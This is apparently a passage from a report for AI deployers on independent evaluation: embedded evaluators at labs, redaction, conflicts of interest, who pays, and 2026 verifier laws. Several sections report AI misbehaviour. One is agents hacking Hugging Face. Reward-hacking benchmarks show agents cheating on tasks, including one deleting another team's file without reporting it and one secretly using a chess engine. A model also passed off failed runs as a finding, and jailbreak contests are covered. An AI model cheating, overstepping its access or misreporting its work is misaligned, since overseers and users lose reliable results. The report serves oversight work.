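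Much of this should carry over to AI. An AI evaluator whose next contract depends on the company it is judging has the same incentive as a pollution auditor in that position. Repeating some of the work is also easier with a chatbot than with pollution measurements. If the evaluator keeps its logs, someone else can re-mark a fifth of the answers in an afternoon.

But a particulate reading has an agreed unit and a legal limit, so a second engineer can show that the first was wrong. It is harder to prove that a report of an assistant's error rate is false, because the rate depends on how the evaluator defines an error. Random assignment also requires enough roughly interchangeable auditors. Plenty of firms could test an insurance chatbot, but very few could search a leading model for hidden aims.

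The regulator in Gujarat could fine plants or close them, which is probably why the dirtiest ones responded to honest reports. Most vendors face no comparable penalties. Because the trial tested the changes as a package, it also can't show what a payment pool would achieve without random assignment and repeat measurements.

The trial also dealt mainly with false readings, whereas the disputes over vendors' figures for sepsis and legal research were mostly about definitions and the choice of questions. Paying evaluators independently of the vendor wouldn't fix those problems if the vendor still chose the questions.

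### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the evaluation nonprofit METR was among those that investigated. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called employee-like access "a great idea" the same day. Later that month both companies signed the White House accord, in which leading labs agreed to use outside auditors or evaluators.

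METR's team began work at Anthropic in October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic couldn't veto their conclusions. In November OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail, enough to compare two arrangements on the six questions.

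| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluators? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of staff |
| Who pays? | METR says it takes no funding from leading AI companies | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Who sets the questions? | Anthropic proposed a broad role covering commitments, incidents and training | The pilot covers one subject, OpenAI's own alignment tests |
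| Who controls access? | Anthropic, which promises employee-like access | OpenAI, which grants a handful of models and selected records for six weeks and decides on further requests |
| Who may publish? | METR, though Anthropic can redact some material | Transluce, though OpenAI can request redactions and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Who may end it? | Anthropic, since the arrangement is voluntary | The pilot ends after six weeks, and both sides intend a larger one in 2027 |

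Transluce says its access isn't "employee-like". According to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, the assessors at OpenAI have narrow scopes, and only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. Von Arx told NPR that none of the groups can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilots and the choice of partners but concluded that the pilots don't meet Altman's commitment, which seems right on the published terms.

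The four pilots also differ in purpose. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will mainly inform OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. The work may be very useful to OpenAI, but a customer shouldn't count it as an outside check just because it was announced with the other pilots.

OpenAI's treatment of its staff has added to the doubts. Two days after signing the accord, it fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three people who support AI whistleblowers. Outsiders can't tell from the public statements who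 is right. Either way, the remaining employees have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

### The case for going inside

Apollo's pilot shows why evaluators accept these conditions. One claim it will examine is that OpenAI's models haven't tried to subvert their controls during internal use. Only OpenAI has the records of that use, so nobody could check the claim from outside. METR plans to study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It needs versions of the model from partway through training, which customers never see.

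Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It can instead show the material to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions, with whatever supporting evidence they are free to share. The public then has to trust the evaluator, but otherwise it would have to trust Anthropic.

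Critics fear that evaluators will grow too close to the people they evaluate. Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who wants auditors to have access to staff, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go for Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". A company could rotate its evaluators every few months to limit friendships, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

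Amodei compares outside evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Banks can't dismiss their regulators, so the comparison would be much closer if a law required evaluators' access, and Amodei has since proposed one.

There is already some evidence that embedded evaluators can publish uncomfortable findings. In early November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development, and NPR reports that the assessment raised concern in the field. But Amodei had already warned publicly about the same trend in September. A finding that Anthropic hadn't disclosed and didn't want to disclose would better test the right to publish.

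### Redaction

Under Amodei's terms, Anthropic can redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game" on safety. Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

Evaluators probably could not get this kind of access without some redaction, since a full report on a safeguard might explain how to defeat it. But a company can call almost anything "proprietary". It could leave an unfavourable conclusion in place and remove the evidence for it, and readers might then dismiss the conclusion as unsupported.

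The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, proposes a narrower rule. Companies could request redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Because that list still includes intellectual property, the time limit may restrain a company more than the list does. Evaluators would also be able to speak directly to the company's board.

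Apollo's terms include an unusual ban on publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects OpenAI from a report based on one person's mistaken remark, but it also gives the company a good deal of control over the evidence that Chiodo values most. In return, Apollo can say when OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. Transluce will likewise report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. These rights do little harm to a company with nothing to hide, and they let readers see where the evidence has gaps.

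Companies also want time to fix problems before anyone hears about them. In September OpenAI included this among its seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, which attackers could exploit and developers can repair, from flaws in a model's behaviour. This distinction works well for the insurer. If an evaluator finds a way into customers' accounts, the vendor should have time to close it before the evaluator publishes the finding. If the assistant misstates flood cover, disclosing the error doesn't help attackers, and customers who haven't heard about it may rely on the answer.

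### Friends, spouses and shared beliefs

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its supporters think AI could cause human extinction.

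Friendship with a lab's staff would tend to make an evaluator too kind to the lab, while a prior belief that AI may kill everyone would tend to make it too alarmed about the lab's models. An evaluator could have both biases, but they are separate problems that need different remedies.

METR has personal ties to AI companies. Curi reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from leading labs. It also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre it works from hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises this candour but argues that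 rules like those for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself from work on Anthropic.

AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading lab are well placed to evaluate its models. This is a good reason to let former employees work as evaluators, but a weaker one for letting them judge their former team, or a spouse's employer, when a colleague could do it. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are standard remedies in older professions.

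Shared beliefs are harder to deal with, because everyone who evaluates AI has some view of its dangers. These beliefs probably affect what evaluators choose to study more than what they find. A team worried about extinction will look for scheming models and may never test whether an insurance chatbot treats Polish speakers fairly. A sceptic can check a particular result if the evaluator publishes its methods and logs. Using several evaluators with different concerns would widen the choice of subjects. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to do this and to let the evaluators say where they disagree.

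### Who should pay

Kalkar and colleagues point out that outside evaluations of leading models usually happen because the developer agrees to them or commissions them, and in both cases the developer controls the terms. Other industries have tried several alternatives.

| Who pays | A precedent | What it tends to distort |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies | Evaluators compete for repeat business, and vendors can shop for the kindest one |
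| The buyer | Subscribers support *Consumer Reports* | Buyers may wait for someone else to pay, and one that has already signed may want good news |
| A levy on vendors | Listed companies fund the US audit regulator through a fee | Vendors lobby over the fee and the rules, and whoever runs the fund sets the priorities |
| A liability insurer | Car insurers fund crash tests in the United States | Testing follows the harms that lead to claims, so harms nobody sues over get less attention |
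| A public fund | Governments pay for national AI safety institutes | Budgets and priorities change with governments, which may also favour national companies |

Having the vendor pay is the most convenient option because the vendor has the system, the money and a reason to want a report, but this arrangement failed in Gujarat. A contract can remove the worst incentive by fixing the fee in advance, whatever the result. The Forum's letter also rules out evaluators that the company owns or governs, or that have other significant business with it. Anthropic chose Accenture as one of its evaluators, which raises the question of whether Accenture has such business with Anthropic, because it also helps companies adopt Claude.

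Refusing payment doesn't remove every incentive. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it wants the larger assessment planned for 2027 to go ahead, and OpenAI can decide against it. For this reason, Adan and colleagues treat free computing credits from a provider as only partial control. They count a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts. But donors have priorities too, and most who support AI evaluation are more interested in catastrophes than in matters such as insurance excesses.

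For an ordinary product, the buyer is probably the best party to pay for the test. An insurer that commissions the test can choose the evaluator and require that the test include questions from the insurer's own customers. This doesn't make the evaluator neutral, because the insurer's project team may still hope the product passes, so the claims department should sign the contract and receive the report.

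A levy is more attractive for the few models that underlie thousands of products, since no single customer has much reason to pay for testing them. It comes closest to the central pool in Gujarat if someone other than the vendors assigns the evaluators. If vendors pay into a fund and then choose from a list of approved firms, the firms still have to please the vendors.

### What to look for in an "independent" report

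The insurer can check the 20-page report for a few terms. A report that omits them may still be accurate, but the insurer should ask about each missing term before relying on the report.

- **Selection.** The report says who chose the evaluator and why, and whether the vendor had commissioned other evaluations of the same version.
- **Money.** The fee didn't depend on the result. The report lists any other business between the two companies, and any shares, recent jobs or family ties that connect the evaluators to the vendor.
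- **Questions.** The evaluator wrote them or could change them freely, and the report lists any subjects that the vendor ruled out.
- **Access.** The report says how the evaluator confirmed that it had the version customers use, how long it had, and which requests the vendor refused.
- **Publication.** The evaluator could publish an unfavourable result by a fixed date. If the vendor saw a draft, the report says what changed as a result.
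- **Redactions.** The report says whether anything missing was important to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has a short statement of this kind near the top: except where the report notes otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators also list the private evidence they saw and try to mark where they relied on it.
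- **Ending.** The vendor couldn't stop the work because of what it was finding, or the evaluator could say publicly that it had.

If the vendor won't answer, the insurer should treat the report as first-party evidence, like a test by the vendor's own staff. The results may still be informative, and the insurer can ask the same seven questions about them that it asked about the 2% figure.

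## Tests a deployer can run, buy or share

A company that doubts its vendor's "independent" report can get evidence elsewhere, but first it has to decide whether the use justifies the expense.

### How much checking a use deserves

Kalkar and colleagues divide this decision into two questions, whether the use needs an evaluation and whether an outsider has to do it. They want lawmakers to set criteria for the second, including how severe and reversible the harm could be, how much the system does on its own, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Other criteria are whether the system uses sensitive data, whether people can contest its decisions, and whether existing oversight can already assess it. A deployer can apply the same criteria to its own purchases without waiting for a law.

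The example of one model that drafts emails and screens job applicants looks like this under the main criteria:

| Criterion | Drafting emails | Screening job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | An awkward or mistaken message | A lost job |
| Reversibility | The sender can fix the draft, or apologise | Someone else soon fills the vacancy |
| Autonomy | An employee reads and sends each draft | The software may reject people whom no recruiter ever sees |
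| Scale | A few recipients at a time | Everyone who applies |
| Vulnerability | Mostly colleagues and business contacts | People who need work, some of them disabled or long unemployed |
| Chance to object | The recipient can reply | Applicants rarely learn why they failed |

Employees who read each email the model drafts are already checking it, and a manager could learn most of what else there is to know by asking them to save the worst drafts for a month. Nobody checks software that screens job applicants this way. An employer sees how its hires turn out but never sees the work of the people it rejected, so its records don't show which rejections were wrong. Finding those requires recruiters to review a random sample of rejected applications without knowing what the software decided. The employer also has a legal reason to prefer not to find a pattern, which is a good argument for having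 an outsider run the test.

Kalkar and colleagues all belong to a foundation for independent evaluation, but they accept that a developer's own testing, or proof that it follows existing sector rules, is sometimes enough. They don't give a formula for weighing the criteria. Averaging them would be a mistake, because a tool that sets doses for twelve patients a year affects few people, yet the severity of an error is reason enough to check it. The answer also depends on how a tool is used. If the email tool began sending insurance claim refusals that nobody had read, it would belong much closer to the right-hand column.

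The insurer's assistant falls between the two. It answers customers without human review, and a wrong answer about a burst pipe can be expensive. But the insurer can usually correct the mistake by honouring what the assistant said, so a careful test by its own staff is probably enough. The version that can change accounts and waive excesses deserves an outside attempt to break it before launch. The case for a full outside evaluation is strongest for a tool that prices life cover, because it uses health data and affects whether people can afford insurance.

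None of the main ways to get evidence requires a new law:

| Option | Main cost to the insurer | Does it test the insurer's own configuration? |
|---|---|---|
| In-house test | Staff time | Yes |
| Commercial assessment | A fee, and some staff time | If the contract requires it |
| Certificate with insurance | None directly, though the vendor may raise its price | Usually not |
| Sector pool | A share of the bill, and the work of agreeing on a test | Partly |
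| Public tracker | None | No |

### Testing on your own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on the work its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October trial with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports on a November trial of six recent models.

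Epoch holds the models to the standard it expects of an employee. People grade each output against a list of requirements, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could give the task to the model. In November no model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model that grades itself may score its work too highly.

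The insurer could not have predicted the 17-point gap from public benchmarks. The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced Fable 5.2's score of 174, then a record, in *The Epoch Brief* a few days before the November results. Another new benchmark puts the two models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, though they call it bad at software engineering. Each ranking could be right for its own tasks. Customer service isn't among the 11 fields, so the insurer has little reason to prefer one ranking to another.

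In the October trial, the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't put AI 65% of the way to doing the job, since models may be meeting the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those outputs if an employee had submitted it.

One mistake from that trial shows why it helps to have graders who know the work. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who checked only for a clear and interesting result could easily have accepted the write-up.

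Epoch's trial has weaknesses that a deployer's own trial would share. It has only eleven tasks, and the graders work for an organisation that is testing whether software can do its employees' jobs, which might make them strict. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. That success may be the trial's most useful result, since Epoch now partly automates chart-making, but dropping tasks once models can do them keeps the average score low. The insurer should keep its easy questions, because a later version of the assistant might start getting them wrong.

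Hong and colleagues say that this kind of test takes more work than most standard benchmarks. The insurer's test of 3,000 questions required claims handlers to read 716 answers. At 18 answers an hour, that takes about 40 hours, or one person's working week. Collecting the questions and removing personal details would probably take longer. An insurer with a claims department can manage this, but perhaps a broker with four employees can't.

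In-house testing works less well when the aim is to attack the system. Claims handlers know which answers are wrong, but few of them know how to hide instructions for an AI in an uploaded photograph. They also can't examine the underlying model, and a regulator or court may give their findings less weight than an outsider's. Some software contracts restrict testing or the publication of results, so the insurer should settle those terms before it signs.

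### Buying an assessment

Accounting firms, consultancies and specialist testing companies sell assessments of AI systems. The buyer and assessor agree on a scope, then the assessor reviews documents or runs tests and gives the buyer a report. Assessors rarely publish prices. Cost estimates for auditing a leading developer are a poor guide to what a deployer would pay, because testing one insurance chatbot, for example, is a much smaller job.

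The scope of the assessment matters more than which firm does it. If the insurer contracts only for "an assessment of the assistant", it may receive only a review of the vendor's policies. It could instead require tests of the assistant as its customers will use it, with the forty booklets loaded, and ask for every marked answer and log. The claims handlers lack skill in attacking systems, so the assessor should provide it, but the handlers should still decide what counts as a wrong answer.

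There is no standard way to do this work yet. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built a prototype with four parts:

1. A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage, from the first proposal to monitoring in use.
2. An interview protocol gives the assessor questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people the system affects.
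3. A maturity matrix describes good practice at each stage, so that the assessor can grade both the process and its results.
4. A report template, based on business accounting, includes recommendations for improving the system.

The prototype covers causes as well as results. Suppose the insurer's own test shows that the assistant sometimes quotes last year's excess. Interviews might reveal that the product team thinks the claims department removes old booklets from the folder, while the claims department thinks the software does. A test could measure how often such errors occur without revealing that nobody has the job of preventing them.

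Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report that the prototype was usable in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each system. They call this early evidence, and it is quite thin. The researchers ran both pilots themselves, so nobody knows whether another assessor would reach the same grades, and the experts judged how useful the method seemed without running it. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge they haven't shown that a better process leads to better behaviour.

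A buyer should check what such a report means by "third-party". Kim and colleagues use the term for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include an employee from another department of the same company. ISO/IEC would call that employee's work first-party.

### Certificates that come with insurance

A company that insures against AI failures loses money if it misjudges a system, so it has a reason to want accurate tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in 2025, has built its business on this idea. It publishes a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. To certify an agent, an auditor reviews the vendor's policies and safeguards, and testers try to make the agent leak data, produce harmful or invented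 answers, and misuse its tools. The certificate lasts a year, but the vendor must repeat the technical tests at least every three months. Certification can help the vendor buy insurance against some of the losses its agent causes.

This certificate is more relevant to the insurer's question than a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because it involves testing the agent itself. Quarterly testing is also much better than a single test at launch. When the vendor moved the assistant to a new model in September, a quarterly schedule would have produced results for the new version by December at the latest, though customers could have been using it for most of that time.

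The vendor pays for the certificate, and the tests normally cover the vendor's own set-up, not the insurer's booklets or its Polish-speaking customers. The insurer should also ask to see the test report, because a pass doesn't show how often the assistant is wrong. AIUC has mixed incentives because it sells insurance as well as certifying products, so it wants certified customers as well as low claims. Its willingness to insure a product is good evidence only if whoever backs the policy would bear a substantial part of the loss.

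Ordinary business insurance may no longer cover AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional general liability exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a far broader exclusion for management and professional liability that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. A deployer relying on its existing policies should check for such wording at the next renewal.

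Insurers are wary partly because a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, as a flood can for home insurers.

Even a dedicated AI insurance policy may not protect the deployer. A policy held by the vendor typically covers the vendor's legal liability, which its contract with the deployer may limit to a year's fees. Suppose an insurer's AI assistant wrongly tells 500 of its own customers that they have flood cover, and the insurer decides to honour the answers. The insurer might recover very little of the cost from the vendor's policy. Before relying on such a policy, a deployer should find out the limit, the exclusions, who can claim and whether cover continues after a change of model.

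### Sharing a test within a sector

Ten insurers that use the same assistant could share one test and split the cost of the test software, the hostile cases and an outside assessor. A vendor is also more likely to cooperate with ten customers than with one.

Pooling also gives insurers more data. Suppose each insurer contributes 300 questions and the assistant gets 30 of the 3,000 wrong. The error rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 1.4%, so the insurers can conclude that the average error rate is below 2%. An insurer with 3 errors in its own 300 questions would have an interval from 0.3% to 2.9%, so it couldn't conclude this alone.

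But the average may not apply to every member. If 15 of the 30 errors came from one insurer, its rate would be 5%, while the other nine would have a combined rate below 0.6%. That insurer might have confusing booklets or more customers who write in Polish. A pool should give each member its own results as well as the average, and a member with unusual results should test further. The pool also needs new questions each time it tests. Because the members compete, they need legal advice on what they can share.

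The best-known plan for pooled testing is for American hospitals. In December 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospital systems and technology companies, proposed a national network of *assurance laboratories*. The laboratories would test models on data from several health systems, so small hospitals would not need to build their own test teams. In 2024, the coalition drafted rules for certifying the laboratories.

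The proposal met two main objections. Some of the hospital systems likely to run laboratories also develop AI or work with companies that do, and small developers feared having to pay for approval from an organisation that included their largest rivals. Republicans in Congress raised these concerns, and in 2025 a senior official at the US health department publicly opposed giving the coalition a regulatory role. By the end of that year, the coalition had produced guidance and a standard form for describing models, but its laboratories had not become a regular source of published test results.

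Hospitals have had more success by publishing separate studies. The 22 outside studies of Epic's models that Patel and colleagues collected work much like an unplanned pool. A hospital considering the missed-appointments model can read that it did badly elsewhere and skip a trial. The studies are less helpful for setting up a model that performs well, since each new hospital still has to find its own alert threshold for the second sepsis model.

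Public agencies in the GovAI Coalition already share a questionnaire for vendors. They could get more from sharing by adding a common set of test questions.

### Using public trackers

Some organisations test new models as they come out and publish the results for anyone to use. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It contains 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, one of which measures *reward hacking*, where an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task.

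According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals in New*, this benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, someone asks an agent to free up space in a store of files that several teams share. An agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The tracker gives each model's average rate of cheating over the 25 scenarios:

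| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is large enough to affect a purchase. If the insurer's vendor planned to run the account-changing agent on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the insurer should ask why. The difference between 0.8% and 1.1% is too small to matter, especially with only 25 scenarios. A rate of about 4% is ambiguous, because it could come from constant cheating in one scenario or occasional cheating in all of them.

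The rates also depend heavily on the instructions an agent receives. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment, telling the model, Astra, that it was being tested on its own ability at chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. Hoang then added that "your own ability" meant what the model can work out for itself, and Astra didn't use the program in any of five attempts. The change is too large to be chance, even with only five attempts. Whether the first 20 attempts were cheating depends on how one reads the original instruction.

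Stricter instructions don't always reduce cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the prompt. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four models a stricter prompt increased cheating. Because models respond differently to the same warning, a deployer's own prompt could change how the models rank as well as how often they cheat. Kouremetis works for Dreadnode, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

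Measured cheating rates also depend on how cheating is detected. Kouremetis contrasts these results with an earlier NIST finding of cheating in just 0.3% of the records from one cybersecurity benchmark. NIST had searched old records and says that its tool could have missed some cheating, so its figures cover only what the tool detected and shouldn't be read as absolute claims about any model. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs in the institute's cybersecurity tests. That figure shouldn't be inserted between Neon and Hydrogen in Gray Swan's table, because the tasks and the definition of cheating differ.

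Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether a scenario was fair. Its results include one of its own products, a Nemotron model listed under the name of Gray Swan's Cygnet line. Gray Swan publishes a way to report errors and an independence policy, which is worth reading before relying on a comparison that includes Cygnet.

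Its public contests help deployers judge the brochure's claim that nobody can talk the assistant into approving a payment. In a November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages trying to make models misbehave, and about a quarter of the people succeeded at least once. Attempts on the most resistant model succeeded 0.3% of the time. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, a caller who tried 300 times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The contest's attacks weren't about insurance, and real attempts aren't independent, but the result is a good reason to limit what the assistant can do and how often one caller can try.

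The tracker tests models, not the finished product, so the insurer can use the public rates only to decide which models to consider. The insurer can then write 25 tasks of its own, such as adding a driver whose identity check fails, and run them under both the vendor's prompt and a stricter one that defines exactly what the agent may not do.

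## Government evaluators, licensed verifiers and compulsory audits

The insurer has so far had to judge testing firms for itself because there is no official list of competent ones. Several American states passed laws in 2026 that may eventually produce such lists. The laws rely on *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), outside bodies that a government licenses or designates to check whether AI systems meet set criteria. Some governments also test models themselves, and New York City has required outside audits of certain hiring tools since 2023.

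### How a licensed verifier would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose a detailed design for IVOs. If the insurer's vendor hired a verifier under this design, the work would go roughly like this:

1. **Designation.** A government agency, or a separate body with that job, decides which organisations qualify as verifiers and can later remove them. Verifiers can't certify their own competence.
2. **Boundary.** The verifier writes down what it will examine: the version of the assistant, the forty booklets, the customers and languages, the tools the assistant can use, and what staff do when it transfers a call. It also lists what it will leave out.
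3. **Plan.** The verifier preregisters its question, its methods and the evidence it needs. It must justify later changes, and its report separates the planned tests from any it thought of along the way.
4. **Access.** The vendor and the model's developer supply the evidence. A company that objects to a request has to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator settles the matter if the two sides can't agree.
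5. **Findings.** The report gives what passed, what failed and what the verifier couldn't assess.
6. **Response.** The vendor corrects the faults or disputes them, and the verifier retests the corrections.
7. **Publication.** The insurer gets the findings about its own use without the developer's trade secrets. The public gets a short statement of the boundary, the overall result and the limitations.

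Allowing "insufficient evidence" as a result would probably help the insurer most. If the vendor refused to release its Polish conversations, a verifier that could only pass or fail the assistant might leave Polish out and pass the rest. Under this design, the verifier would have to report that it couldn't assess Polish, and why, so the vendor would gain nothing by refusing.

The design also needs an arbitrator, a panel for technical disputes and an agency to supervise the verifiers, and hardly any of this exists yet. The full design would be excessive for one insurance chatbot, but the insurer could put the written boundary, the plan and the option of "insufficient evidence" into an ordinary contract with a testing firm.

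A verifier's findings should also expire. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. When the vendor moved the assistant to a newer model in September, a finding from March would have lapsed that day, while a one-year certificate would have stayed valid for another six months. Fixed dates are easier for a buyer to check, so a sensible certificate would have both an expiry date and a list of conditions that end it early.

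### What the laws of 2026 require

Four states passed laws on verifiers or auditors in 2026, and Congress has a bill and an earlier discussion draft. The table compares them.

| Measure | Status | What someone checks | Compulsory? | Would a deployer learn about its own use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | Whether a would-be verifier is competent and independent | No | Only if it or its vendor hires a verifier for that use |
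| California AB 1405 | Law; registration from January 2029 | The controls a company needs to comply with state law | Registration is; the law doesn't order any audits | Only if the audit covers that use |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot from October 2027 to March 2031 | Whether models stay within agreed limits for particular harms | No | Possibly, if the verification covers that use |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from January 2028 | Whether large developers follow the Act and their own safety frameworks | Yes | No |
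| Virginia HB 797 | Law; study due November 2026 | Whether the state should license verifiers at all | Only for the commission doing the study | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House | How the largest developers reduce catastrophic risk | Yes, if it passes | No |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Catastrophic risk from leading models | Yes, if it becomes law | No |

**California's** governor signed two laws on 9 September. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for designating verifiers and the procedures for suspending them. A verifier may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must report to the state every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the law,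 calls it a voluntary, flexible framework, and the law explicitly doesn't require developers or deployers to hire a verifier.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have designated verifying bodies for three years at a time and presumed, unless someone proved otherwise, that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. In the final law, designation has no fixed term, and a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. Developers therefore have less reason to hire a verifier, but an injured customer will find it easier to challenge a certificate. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) prints the final text below a summary of a state AI commission that the final law doesn't create, so readers should check which version a summary describes.

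From 2029, the second law, AB 1405, requires anyone to register before offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit". This is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a firm that only counts the assistant's wrong answers may not have to register. A registered auditor may never have tested a chatbot, and the state will publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement.

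AB 1405 requires auditors to list in their reports anything within the scope that they didn't assess, and any material gaps in their evidence or access, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This is a good rule, and a buyer anywhere could copy it into a contract. The report goes to the company under audit, so its customers will have to ask for a copy. Auditors also can't examine their own work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at that company in the past 12 months. The final law bars auditors from taking a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have extended that ban for a year afterwards.

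**Connecticut** will let up to five verifiers take part in a pilot. Under section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant proposes which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the state's consumer protection department decides whether to approve the proposal. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this approach, describes the state as setting the safety goals, although the applicants draft the details. The department could still insist on demanding targets.

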